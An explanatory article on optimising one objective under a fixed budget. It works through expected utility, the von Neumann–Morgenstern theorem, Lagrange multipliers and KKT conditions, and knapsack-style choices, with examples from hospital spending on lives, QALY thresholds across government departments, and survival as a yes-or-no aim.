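# Optimising a single objective with limited resources

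## Objectives, outcomes and budgets

Optimising a single objective with limited resources means choosing, from the actions an agent's resources allow, one that does best by a single measure. For example, a person might have £10,000 on 1 January, no income for the rest of the year, and a single aim, which could be either to be alive on 31 December or to have as much money as possible on that date. The money and the options are the same in both cases, but a heart operation that is an obvious purchase for someone who wants to live through the year is a loss for someone who counts only the closing balance. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and aims bear on its choices, uses the same terms for both cases.

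An action is anything the person can do with the money, such as paying the surgeon, buying shares or leaving it in the bank. A policy is a rule for the whole year that specifies what she does in each situation she may face. An outcome is a description of how things end up, with enough detail to show how far she has achieved her aim. The objective is the one feature of outcomes by which she ranks them. It can be binary, like survival, which she either achieves or does not, or scalar, like final wealth, which is measured as an amount, where more is better. Her budget is the total she can commit, which here is £10,000, though budgets can also include time and computation. The feasible choices are those that stay within the budget and break no other restriction.

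Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the standard mathematical form as minimising f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each constraint, where x is the thing to choose and f₀ is the objective. Someone who wants to maximise her wealth minimises its negative, and her £10,000 budget becomes the constraint that spending minus £10,000 must not exceed zero. An x that meets every constraint is feasible, and it is optimal if no other feasible x does better. Several may tie. There may also be no optimal x. If she insists on rent, food and medicine that together cost £12,000, no plan is feasible. If a bank would lend her unlimited sums at 3% and a borrower would take them at 5%, she could improve on any plan by borrowing and lending more, which a budget normally prevents.

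### What "optimises for" can mean

"X optimises for Y" can mean that X's choice is the best available one for Y, that X makes the choice because it tends to produce Y, or that X's outcome is unusually high in Y, however it came about.

The claim that something makes the best available choice is the one that fits the mathematics, and it doesn't require that thing to have a mind. Boyd and Vandenberghe list models that treat something as if it were solving an optimisation problem: a person maximises expected utility, an organism maximises its reproductive success, and the currents in a circuit minimise total power. They describe all but the circuit model as very crude, but say that these crude models often work very well. Such a model predicts behaviour from an objective and a feasible set, without specifying what produces the behaviour.

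*Teleological Explanations* (Trusted, 1987) quotes a formula by the philosopher Larry Wright for explaining behaviour by its goal. S does B for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. Without the second condition, any behaviour with a useful effect would count as aimed at that effect.

Calling an outcome unusual means comparing it with what would have happened by default. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) quantifies this comparison by how unlikely random selection is to produce an outcome at least as good.

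A saver's choice can be the best available for wealth, be explained by the prospect of wealth, or lead to unusual wealth, and each of these can easily be true without the others. Suppose she picks the account with the best interest rate on the market because she likes the colour of the card. If she can only open a savings account, her choice is the best available for wealth, but the interest rate doesn't explain it, and having a few pounds more than her neighbour is not unusual. Suppose instead that she buys a share fund because such funds tend to grow, but overlooks another that holds the same shares for half the fee. The prospect of wealth explains her choice, but it wasn't the best one available. Or suppose she buys a raffle ticket to help her local school and wins £50,000. Her outcome is remarkable, but the ticket was a poor way to pursue wealth, and she didn't buy it for that reason.

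No agreed definition settles which of these claims the word "optimisation" should imply. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page from a research group in the theory of agents, says that optimisation "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", but acknowledges that researchers define it differently. Evidence for one claim may therefore be poor evidence for another. A large fortune, for example, is an unusual outcome, but showing that its owner chose well requires knowing what else she could have done, and showing that she was pursuing money requires knowing something about her reasons.

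### Uncertain outcomes and expected value

So far each plan has had only one possible result, which is rarely true in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes acts, which the agent can perform, from states, which are outside her control and influence what happens. An act and a state together determine an outcome. Assigning probabilities to the states therefore gives each act a probability distribution over outcomes, which is a list of the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with the probabilities summing to one.

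If survival is all that matters, there are only two outcomes, and the person can rank her plans by her chance of being alive. Ranking plans by wealth is harder, because preferring more wealth to less does not determine how she should rank a sure £10,500 against an even chance of £24,000 or nothing.

One answer is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 24,000 + 0.5 × 0 = £12,000, which beats £10,500, although she will never actually receive £12,000. A common defence is that over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average gain per round is very likely to be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three objections: people make many important decisions only once or a few times, successive trials often affect one another, and a high probability is not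 a guarantee. The saver has this year only once, and if she loses everything in March, she can't play any further rounds.

Daniel Bernoulli raised a different difficulty in 1738. A lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and costs 9,000. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats for rich and poor alike, yet Bernoulli thought it sensible for a rich man to buy it and foolish for a pauper. His explanation was that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Expected utility allows for this by averaging numbers that stand for the worth of outcomes to the agent, in place of the sums themselves:

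EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, u(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

The order of the outcomes is not enough to fix their utilities, because utilities with the same order can lead to different decisions. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry without an umbrella to carry has utility 10, being dry with one has utility 5, and being wet has utility 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

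### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed deriving an agent's utilities from its preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of prizes with stated probabilities, and a prize may itself be a lottery. Their theorem rests on four conditions.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that this holds automatically if preference just means what an agent would choose, since she must choose something. It is much less obvious if preference is a judgement that explains the choice, because she may have made no such judgement.

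Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in an agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B. This looks wrong when A is death, B is the status quo and C is an extra ten dollars, since many people would say they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

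Independence means that an agent's preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains this with food. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

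The best-known counterexample to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets, of which one pays nothing, 33 pay 2,500 dollars and 66 pay 2,400. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. If we set the utility of receiving nothing, u(0), to 0, the first preference implies 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) and the second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both. Some think the choosers are making a mistake, while others treat their choices as evidence against Independence.

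If an agent satisfies all four conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Conversely, anyone whose preferences follow expected utility in this way satisfies the four conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show how lotteries yield numerical utilities. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. On a scale where they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both rank all lotteries the same way, because the expected value of 4u + 1 is four times the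 expected value of u, plus one. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant. Preferences therefore fix utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a single outcome's utility carries no information on its own.

If the person with £10,000 wants only to survive, the only outcomes that matter are alive and dead, and choosing a zero and a unit fixes the utility of both. Everyone with this aim therefore has in effect the same utility function, 1 for alive and 0 for dead. If the aim is more money, there are thousands of possible levels of wealth. Fixing the utility of two of them leaves the rest of the curve open, so people who all want more money can have utility curves with very different shapes.

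The theorem also does not imply that the agent calculates anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who object that an agent whose choices fit an expected-utility description also fits other descriptions, on which she has different beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. The theorem supports a claim about which choices rank highest for her, but it does not explain those choices. Arguments from wasted resources bear on the separate question of why an agent should satisfy the four conditions.

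### Objectives and constraints

Suppose the saver now wants to maximise her expected wealth while keeping the chance of ruin, the event that her money runs out and she can no longer act, at or below 1%. Wealth is still the objective, and the limit on ruin is a constraint. The constraint rules out a plan with a 1.1% chance of ruin, however much the plan would earn, but does not penalise a plan with a 0.9% chance relative to one with no chance of ruin.

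Her £10,000 budget is also a constraint, but it is a fact about her situation, whereas the 1% is a rule she chose. Because that rule is part of what she wants, one might expect to be able to express it within a single objective by including a suitable penalty for risk.

A fixed penalty on risk does not always lead to the best policy under a limit on risk. Suppose the chance of ruin must not exceed 1%. A safe plan yields £10,500 with no chance of ruin, and a bold plan has an expected yield of £14,000 with a 4% chance of ruin. The bold plan alone breaks the limit, but choosing it at random with probability one quarter, and the safe plan otherwise, gives a 1% chance of ruin before the draw and an expected yield of £11,375. This random policy is the best one available. If each percentage point of risk instead carries a penalty, the bold plan scores higher when the penalty is below £875 and the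 safe plan scores higher when it is above. At exactly £875, both plans and every mixture of them score £10,500, so no penalty singles out the best mixture.

Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), makes the general case for constrained Markov decision processes, multi-step problems in which an agent maximises one reward while other rewards restrict its policies. Even if the rewards are combined into one using ideal weights, the combined reward typically has many optimal policies, some of which violate the original constraints. He also grants that random decisions can be hard to account for in practice.

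The rule on ruin also conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small example, and the saver's plans have the same structure if she ranks everything that breaks the rule below everything that keeps it. She then prefers the safe plan to the bold one. If each is mixed with a three-quarters chance of the safe plan, the safe plan is unchanged, but the bold one becomes the mixture worth £11,375, which she prefers to the safe plan. This reversal violates independence. Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks the mixture above the safe plan and the safe plan above the bold one, so continuity requires some combination of the mixture and the bold plan that she finds exactly as good as the safe plan. There is none, because any extra chance of the bold plan raises the mixture's risk of ruin above 1%, and she then ranks it below the safe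 plan. No utility function over outcomes can reproduce such preferences. She could satisfy the conditions by giving ruin a very low utility, but she would then be trading risk against money at some rate instead of keeping a fixed limit of 1%.

### What a single objective leaves open

Even without constraints, the objective "as rich as possible" is incomplete without a horizon, the date up to which she judges the result. Repairing a roof may lose money by December but be worth the cost over ten years. If she has no fixed end date, she may discount, counting each year's gains for less than those of the year before. At a factor of 0.9 a year, £2,000 ten years from now counts for about £700, so she should prefer £1,000 today. Without discounting, she should wait for the £2,000. Bowling and colleagues fit total, discounted and average reward into one general formula, but the agent's preferences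 determine which one applies.

She also has to decide what counts as final wealth and what counts as the budget. Final wealth could be her bank balance alone, or it could include the roof. The budget could be just the £10,000, or it could include her working hours and whatever she could borrow. If it leaves out her hours, a plan that takes three hundred of them to earn an extra £200 looks worthwhile.

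The best choice also depends on how the objective treats uncertainty. The even chance of £24,000 gives higher expected wealth than the sure £10,500, but it ranks lower if options are judged by their worst case, because it may pay nothing. A penalty on variance can change the form of the best policy as well as which option ranks first. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. An agent that maximises the expected total always chooses 1. Under a heavy enough penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward so that the total is always 1, even though an agent that first received 1 then gives up a second reward of 1.

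## What efficient use of a whole budget requires

An allocation is efficient if no other feasible use of the same budget does better on the objective. Suppose for now that the agent knows exactly what each use will yield. She has 100 units of money to divide between two projects and wants the largest total yield. Putting x into the first project yields 2√x, and putting y into the second yields √y. Both projects have diminishing returns, meaning each further unit adds less than the one before.

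### Equal marginal returns

An equal split yields 2√50 + √50, or about 21.21. Whether she can do better depends on the projects' marginal returns, the gains from one more small unit of money in each. The first project's marginal return is 1/√x and the second's is 1/(2√y), so at an equal split they are about 0.14 and 0.07. Moving one unit from the second project to the first therefore gains about twice as much as it loses, and raises the total to 21.28.

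Each further move of money from the second project to the first gains less, because the first's marginal return falls and the second's rises. The marginal returns are equal when x is four times y. With 80 in the first project and 20 in the second, the total is 22.36, and moving money in either direction does not improve it. Putting all 100 into the first project yields only 20, even though that project returns more at any given level of spending.

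The same reasoning applies to any number of uses. If two funded uses have different marginal returns, she can gain by moving a little money from the lower to the higher. In an efficient allocation, therefore, every use that receives money has the same marginal return. There is no money to take from a use that receives none, so its first unit may return less than this common rate, but it cannot return more.

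Average returns can mislead. Suppose a third project returns a flat 0.2 per unit. She should cut the first project to 25 and the second to 6.25, where their marginal returns are also 0.2, and put the remaining 68.75 into the third. The total return rises to 26.25. The first two projects now return 0.4 per unit on average, twice as much as the third, but she has no reason to move money back, because the next unit in either would return slightly less than 0.2.

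With only the two original projects and a budget of b, the best total is √(5b). A budget of 101 would yield 22.47, about 0.11 more than a budget of 100. At a budget of 100, the best total rises at a rate of 0.112 per unit of budget, which economists call the shadow price of the budget. It equals the common marginal return at the best split, since a small extra amount gains the same whichever project receives it. An extra unit of budget is worth having if getting it means giving up less than 0.112 units of what the projects yield.

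### Lagrange multipliers and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

The usual method for finding such a split replaces the limit on spending with a price. For the two projects, the function to maximise, which mathematicians call the Lagrangian, is

L(x, y, λ) = 2√x + √y + λ(100 − x − y)

The first two terms are the yield. The last term subtracts λ for every unit she spends above 100 and adds λ for every unit she leaves unspent. For a given λ, she ignores the limit and picks the x and y that maximise L, which means funding each project until its marginal return falls to λ. At λ = 0.2 she would spend 31.25, and at λ = 0.1 she would spend 125. At λ = 0.112 she spends 100, split 80 and 20.

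The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves that a price found in this way always leads to a best allocation. Suppose an allocation maximises L and uses exactly the budget. For every allocation that uses exactly the budget, the last term of L is zero, so L equals the yield. None of them has a higher L, so none has a higher yield. The proof does not assume diminishing returns, but it does assume that such a price exists, and there may not be one.

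She might also leave some uses without money, or leave part of the budget unspent, so the general conditions have to allow for inequalities. Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming*, supplied them in 1951. Cottle (2012) notes that William Karush had produced the same result in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago in 1939, which is why they now carry all three names. For a budget divided among n uses, the conditions are:

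fᵢ′(xᵢ) ≤ λ for every use i, and fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ if xᵢ > 0

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ b, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every use i

λ ≥ 0, and λ(b − x₁ − x₂ − … − xₙ) = 0

Here xᵢ is the amount that use i receives, fᵢ(xᵢ) is what it yields, fᵢ′(xᵢ) is its marginal return, b is the budget and λ is the shadow price. The first line is the rule about marginal returns. The second keeps her within the budget and excludes negative amounts. The third means that extra budget never has a negative value, and that if she leaves some of the budget unspent, a little more would be worth nothing to her.

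Kuhn and Tucker proved that if every fᵢ is concave, meaning its marginal return never rises, the allocations that meet these conditions are exactly the best ones. Without concavity, allocations that aren't the best may also meet them. Kuhn and Tucker also interpreted the multipliers as prices for scarce inputs, measured in units of the output.

A best choice can even fail to meet them if the limits have an awkward shape. In an example from the same paper, the aim is to maximise x₁ when x₂ can be at most (1 − x₁)³ and neither can be negative. The best point is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the permitted region narrows to a cusp. Raising the limit on x₂ by a thousandth lets x₁ grow by a tenth, and raising it by only a millionth still adds a hundredth. The gain per unit rises without bound as the change shrinks, so no finite number can be the shadow price. An ordinary money budget, in which every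 unit of spending uses one unit of money, has no such points.

### When to concentrate

Spreading money over several uses is better than putting it all into one only if returns diminish. If each use yields a constant return per unit of money, moving money between them doesn't change those returns, so the whole budget should go to the use with the highest return. If two uses tie for the highest return, any division between them is equally good.

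The economist Steven Landsburg used this reasoning to argue that a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should give everything to one charity. Although charities have diminishing returns, a private gift is usually too small to change what the next pound achieves. Suppose other donors have already given 1,000,000 to each of two charities, whose results are 2√x and √y. The next unit achieves 0.001 at the first charity and 0.0005 at the second, and it achieves more at the first until that charity has received 4,000,000. A donor with less than 3,000,000 would therefore do the most good by giving it all to the first, while a foundation with more than that would do better to split its money. The argument doesn't apply to a donor who also wants to support each cause for its own sake, because she has more than one objective.

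With increasing returns, each unit adds more than the one before, so an allocation that equalises marginal returns can be the worst one. For example, two projects might yield x² and y² from x and y units, with a budget of 10 units. An equal split gives each project a marginal return of 10 and yields 50 in total, the lowest possible total when all 10 units are spent. Putting all 10 into either project yields 100.

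Testing only small moves may also miss a much better allocation. Suppose she has 100 units in a project that yields 1 per unit, and could start another that yields x²/10 from x units. Moving one unit would lose 1 and gain 0.1. The new project's marginal return at zero is zero, so her present allocation meets all the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Yet moving all 100 units would raise her total from 100 to 1,000, and any move of more than 10 units would raise it. Projects with high start-up costs, such as building a factory or developing a new vaccine, are likely to follow this pattern, and the only way to judge one is to compare the whole project with whatever else the money could buy.

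Increasing returns can also leave her without a workable price. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the example of maximising x when √x must equal 2. If √x is the amount of a resource she uses and x is her output, doubling the resource quadruples the output. At any price per unit of resource, a large enough output is worth more than the resource it uses, so a buyer limited only by the price would want an unlimited amount. Rewriting the constraint as x² = 16 still requires x to be 4 and makes a price of 1/8 work, but that is a price on x², not on the resource she has in limited supply.

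### Other resources, later dates and money left over

An agent who is short of several resources at once needs a shadow price for each. Suppose a clinic has £100,000 and 80 hours of a surgeon's time, and wants to add as many years to its patients' lives as it can. One kind of operation costs £2,000 and adds three years, another costs £1,000 and adds two, and each takes an hour. The second is cheaper per year gained, but doing only that kind uses up the surgeon's time after 80 operations, gaining 160 years and leaving £20,000 unspent. Doing 20 of the first kind and 60 of the second uses all the money and time, and gains 180 years.

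At that point, another £1,000 or another hour would each add one more year. The more expensive operation uses £2,000 and an hour, which are together worth the three years it adds. The cheaper one uses £1,000 and an hour, which are together worth the two years it adds. If the surgeon had 120 hours, the clinic should do a hundred of the cheaper operations and none of the more expensive ones. Twenty hours would be left over, so the shadow price of an hour would be zero, and another £1,000 would add two years. Stephen Omohundro's resource balance principle applies the same reasoning to the parts of an agent. Time spent working out what to do is another resource with a shadow price.

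This year's money can also be spent next year. If savings earn 5%, a pound held back becomes £1.05, so the last pound spent this year should achieve 1.05 times as much as the last pound spent next year. Suppose someone has £100, and spending £x in either year achieves √x. The best plan is to spend £48.78 now and save the rest, which grows to £53.78. A hospital that pays $500,000 for the last life it saves this year should hold some money back if it expects to save lives for $400,000 each next year. If it loses unspent money at the end of the year, it can't do this, and may pay far more per life in December than it will in January.

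A bank account paying 3% interest returns £1.03 for each pound deposited, however large the deposit. Someone who wants to maximise her closing balance should therefore fund anything else only until its marginal return falls to £1.03 per pound, and leave the rest in the account. The interest rate then sets the shadow price of her budget, because any extra pound would go into the account.

Sometimes, though, spending more of the budget cannot improve the result. Suppose a treatment yields 20x − x² when the patient spends x on it, and she has 100. The yield is highest at x = 10, where the marginal return is zero, and further spending lowers it. The shadow price of her budget is zero, and efficiency requires her to leave 90 unspent. Kuhn and Tucker cover this case too: if the best point lies strictly inside all the limits, every multiplier can be zero. If the yield levelled off after 10 instead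 of falling, spending, keeping or destroying the other 90 would be equally efficient by this one objective.

An agent may have money left over even when she could use more. She may have £3,000 left because the next worthwhile thing costs £4,000.

### The price of a life in a hospital budget

An agent who spends a budget efficiently may act as if she had a price in mind, even if she would refuse to name one. In a psychology experiment from 2000, subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other needs, such as better equipment. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky replies that better equipment presumably saves lives too, and works out what follows if Robert wants only to save as many people as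 possible.

In this version Robert has $100 million and a long list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives, the liver costs $1,000,000 and will save one, and training nurses in hygiene for inserting central lines costs $10,000 and will save an expected hundred. The cost per life is about $33,000 for the machine, $1,000,000 for the liver and $100 for the training. Robert counts every life equally and doesn't value money at all.

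Yudkowsky claims that if Robert saves as many lives as he can, his choices will fit some price per life. If that price is $500,000, for example, he took every option that cost less per life and refused every option that cost more. If no price fits, he could have saved more people with the same money. If he spent $900,000 to save one person and refused an option that would have saved three for the same sum, he could have saved two more people by choosing the second option instead.

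The $500,000 reflects how many lives Robert's money could save elsewhere, not his opinion of what a life is worth. Dollars are interchangeable, so each dollar he spends on one option forgoes the same amount of lifesaving on another. In the terms used above, the shadow price of his budget is one life per $500,000.

Yudkowsky limits the claim to options that are small enough. Robert would have to refuse an option that saved 100,000 people for $200 million, or $2,000 each, because he has only half that sum. With $4 million left, he might also buy an option that costs $4 million and saves eight people because he can't afford the next one, which costs $5 million and saves fifteen. If nothing on the list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Robert may never think of a price at all, perhaps because he considers it taboo, and simply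 rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. The argument also doesn't show that he ought to count lives equally. If he gives more weight to children, it has to deal with rates of exchange among several goods. Yudkowsky describes such demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

### Indivisible options

Large, all-or-nothing options are a harder test of the claim. Suppose a smaller hospital has $10 million and only three options. One costs $6 million and saves twelve people. The other two cost $5 million each and save nine each. The first saves two people per million dollars and the others save 1.8, but buying the first leaves $4 million, which is too little for either of the others. Buying the other two saves eighteen people, and nothing else the hospital can afford saves as many.

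No single price per life is consistent with this choice. Funding the two options that cost about $556,000 per life implies a price of at least that much, but rejecting the one that costs $500,000 per life implies a price of at most $500,000. The allocation is still efficient, so the lack of a consistent price doesn't always mean that the same money could have saved more people.

Yudkowsky's caveat about size can apply to this case, since each option costs at least half the budget. His account of the leftover $4 million doesn't fit, because he says Robert still buys the best options he can afford, whereas this hospital was right to refuse the best option on its list even though it could afford it.

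We can see how much this matters by asking what the hospital could achieve if the options were divisible. Dantzig (1957), in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, reviewed the use of linear programming on discrete choices like this one. Mathematicians call such a choice a knapsack problem when there is a single limit on cost or weight. The relaxation usually credited to Dantzig lets the buyer take fractions of options. The buyer ranks the options by yield per unit of cost, buys them in that order, and takes only part of the last one if the money runs out. The hospital would then buy the whole $6 million option and four fifths of a $5 million one, saving 12 + 7.2 = 19.2 people.

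The hospital can't fund four fifths of a project, but 19.2 lives is an upper limit on what any real allocation could save. The fractional purchase also fits a single price of 1.8 lives per million dollars, at which the $6 million option is worth buying and the others just break even. Anyone who follows that price and drops the fraction loses less than the value of the option they couldn't complete. That loss is serious for the hospital, because buying only the $6 million option saves twelve people instead of eighteen. For Robert, who has a budget of $100 million, the loss is less than two lives if the option at which his money runs out costs at most $1 million and saves lives at $500,000 each.

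The problem can disappear when there are many options. With a hundred copies of each of the three options and a budget of $1,000 million, the best choice is to buy all hundred of the $6 million options and eighty of the $5 million ones. This saves 1,920 people, uses the whole budget and is consistent with a threshold of 1.8 people saved per $1 million.

Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) looks for resource prices without dividing the options. Brooks and Geoffrion state his main theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966): if an allocation maximises the yield minus a charge for the resources it uses, then it yields at least as much as any other allocation that uses no more of any resource. This holds for any yields and any set of options, divisible or not. Everett calls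 the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, but he doesn't promise that it will find one for every budget.

The hospital example illustrates both halves of that statement. At a charge of more than 2 lives per million dollars, no option is worth buying. Between 1.8 and 2, only the $6 million option is worth buying. Below 1.8, all three are, at a total cost of $16 million. At exactly 1.8, the hospital could also buy the $6 million option and one of the others, for $11 million. The method therefore finds the best allocations for budgets of $6 million, $11 million and $16 million, which save 12, 21 and 30 people, but it misses the best allocation for $10 million.

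A graph of the most lives the hospital can save at each budget shows why. According to *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a price exists for a given budget only if a straight line can touch the graph there without passing below it anywhere. The slope of the line is the price. A line through 18 lives at $10 million would need a slope of at most 1.5 to stay above the 12 lives at $6 million, and at least 3 to stay above the 21 lives at $11 million, so no price exists for a budget of $10 million.

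Random choice can fill such gaps, as it did for the saver with a limit on her risk of ruin. Brooks and Geoffrion point out that the linear version of the problem amounts to choosing among allocations at random and judging them by their averages. If the hospital spent $6 million with probability one fifth and $11 million with probability four fifths, on average it would spend $10 million and save 19.2 people. But a hospital with exactly $10 million can't afford this plan, because it would need $11 million four times out of five.

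However, real budgets are often more flexible than that. *Solution of the Lorie-Savage and Similar Integer Programming Problems* applies Everett's method to yes-or-no investment decisions, and argues that the method suits them partly because firms' budgets are usually less strict than in the problem as stated. If the hospital could find another million, it would save three more people, and its purchases would again be consistent with a single price.

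### Prices for health across government departments

Public health systems set prices of this kind openly. Many measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* (Zamora, Garrison and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rule, which is to fund a new treatment if each extra QALY costs less than a threshold. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for most treatments.

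Other departments buy health too, for instance by making roads safer or air cleaner. Cubi-Molla, Mott and colleagues (2023), in *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, searched official documents in Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for the values that departments of health, transport and the environment place on life and health. They converted these into values per QALY and found that the health sector's value was lower in thirteen of fifteen comparisons. Britain's transport guidance values a prevented death at about £2.06 million, or about £73,500 per QALY. In New Zealand, the health figure is about NZ$33,000 per QALY and the transport figure about NZ$246,000. The two exceptions, both for air pollution, are a British estimate for short-term effects and the lower of two Japanese estimates.

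If departments actually produced health at these costs, moving money between them would produce more health. Taking £1 million from projects that cost £73,500 per QALY would lose about 14 QALYs, and spending it at £30,000 per QALY would gain about 33. The health department need not be making a mistake, since a low price per QALY may be right for its budget. The fault would lie in how the government divides money among departments.

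The evidence for waste is weaker than the gap in stated values suggests. Transport and environment departments mostly use their values to compare costs with benefits and to rank projects, and many projects whose benefits exceed their costs never go ahead. Cubi-Molla and colleagues found no published rule for choosing among these projects. They accept that the stated values overstate what these departments will pay, but think the true figure is probably still above the health sector's. Converting the value of a life year into the value of a QALY also requires an assumption about how the two relate, but the pattern persisted when they varied that assumption.

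Departments also produce things other than health. In the model that Cubi-Molla and colleagues use, an extra pound must add the same amount to society's welfare in every department, counting health and everything else. A road scheme may produce less health per pound than a hospital and still be worth funding because it shortens people's journeys. Health per pound can therefore differ between departments, but a year of health must count the same whichever department provides it, because the model has a single social value of health.

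Some unequal prices may be deliberate. NICE allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for what it calls highly specialised technologies. This is inefficient if the aim is as many QALYs as possible, but the government may be pursuing a different aim. Kamm, in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, questions whether maximising health benefits per dollar is always fair. If a permanently damaged ankle makes life 95% as good as it would otherwise be, then curing twenty-one people's ankles counts for more than saving one person's life, provided that all of them would live another ten years. Kamm calls such reasoning problematic. She is criticising the objective, and an administrator who agreed could give extra weight to large benefits or to people who are badly off, and then equalise marginal returns on the weighted total. The administrator would have more difficulty with another view Kamm discusses,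 on which no number of cured headaches could outweigh saving one person from appendicitis, because under any fixed weights, however unequal, curing enough headaches would count for more.

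## Yes-or-no objectives such as survival

An agent optimises for a binary objective by choosing the policy with the highest probability of success. Because there are only two outcomes, every utility function that prefers success to failure ranks policies the same way.

### Why only the probability matters

If a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

EU = p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure) = u(failure) + p × (u(success) − u(failure))

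If the agent prefers success, the difference in the last bracket is positive, so raising p always raises her expected utility. How much she wants to succeed would affect her choices only if she had to weigh success against something else.

Attitudes to risk make no difference either. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) allows for such attitudes in a theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which she illustrates with a choice of jobs. A dull but stable job has utility 4. A start-up has utility 1 if it fails (20% likely), 4 if it does moderately well (50%), 6 if it does very well (29%) and 7 if it is a triumph (1%), so its expected utility is 4.01. We can also get this by starting with the guaranteed 1 and adding each further gain, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much: 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1. Buchak's theory replaces each chance p with r(p), where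 the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person with r(p) = p² values the start-up at 3.10 and takes the stable job, while a bolder one with r(p) = √p values it at 4.88 and joins the start-up.

A binary objective has only one possible gain, so the formula becomes u(failure) + r(p) × (u(success) − u(failure)), where p is the probability of success. As long as r rises with p, the formula ranks policies exactly as p does. The cautious person treats a 90% chance of survival as 0.81 and an 80% chance as 0.64, and still prefers the 90% chance.

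The argument works only if r is strictly increasing. Buchak's summary requires only that r never falls, which would permit ties between different chances of survival, but *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) requires r to be strictly increasing. This ensures that the theory respects stochastic dominance, which means preferring one gamble to another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some. For a binary objective, the gamble with the higher chance of success always stochastically dominates. Easwaran cites a suggestion by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that respecting stochastic dominance may be the only property that all reasonable decision theories share. If so, they all favour the option with the highest chance of survival when the probabilities are known.

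Maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, is an exception. Death is the worst outcome of any plan that carries some risk of it, so someone using maximin is indifferent between a 99% chance of survival and a 1% chance. Easwaran shows that a theory can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still satisfy stochastic dominance, so even extreme caution doesn't require this indifference.

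Researchers who write planning programs for robots use the same criterion. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, describes planning to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, and choosing among plans by expected cost if the goal is certain to be reached. It also discusses a lunar rover that must reach a site within an energy limit. The rover's utility is one if it keeps within the limit and zero otherwise.

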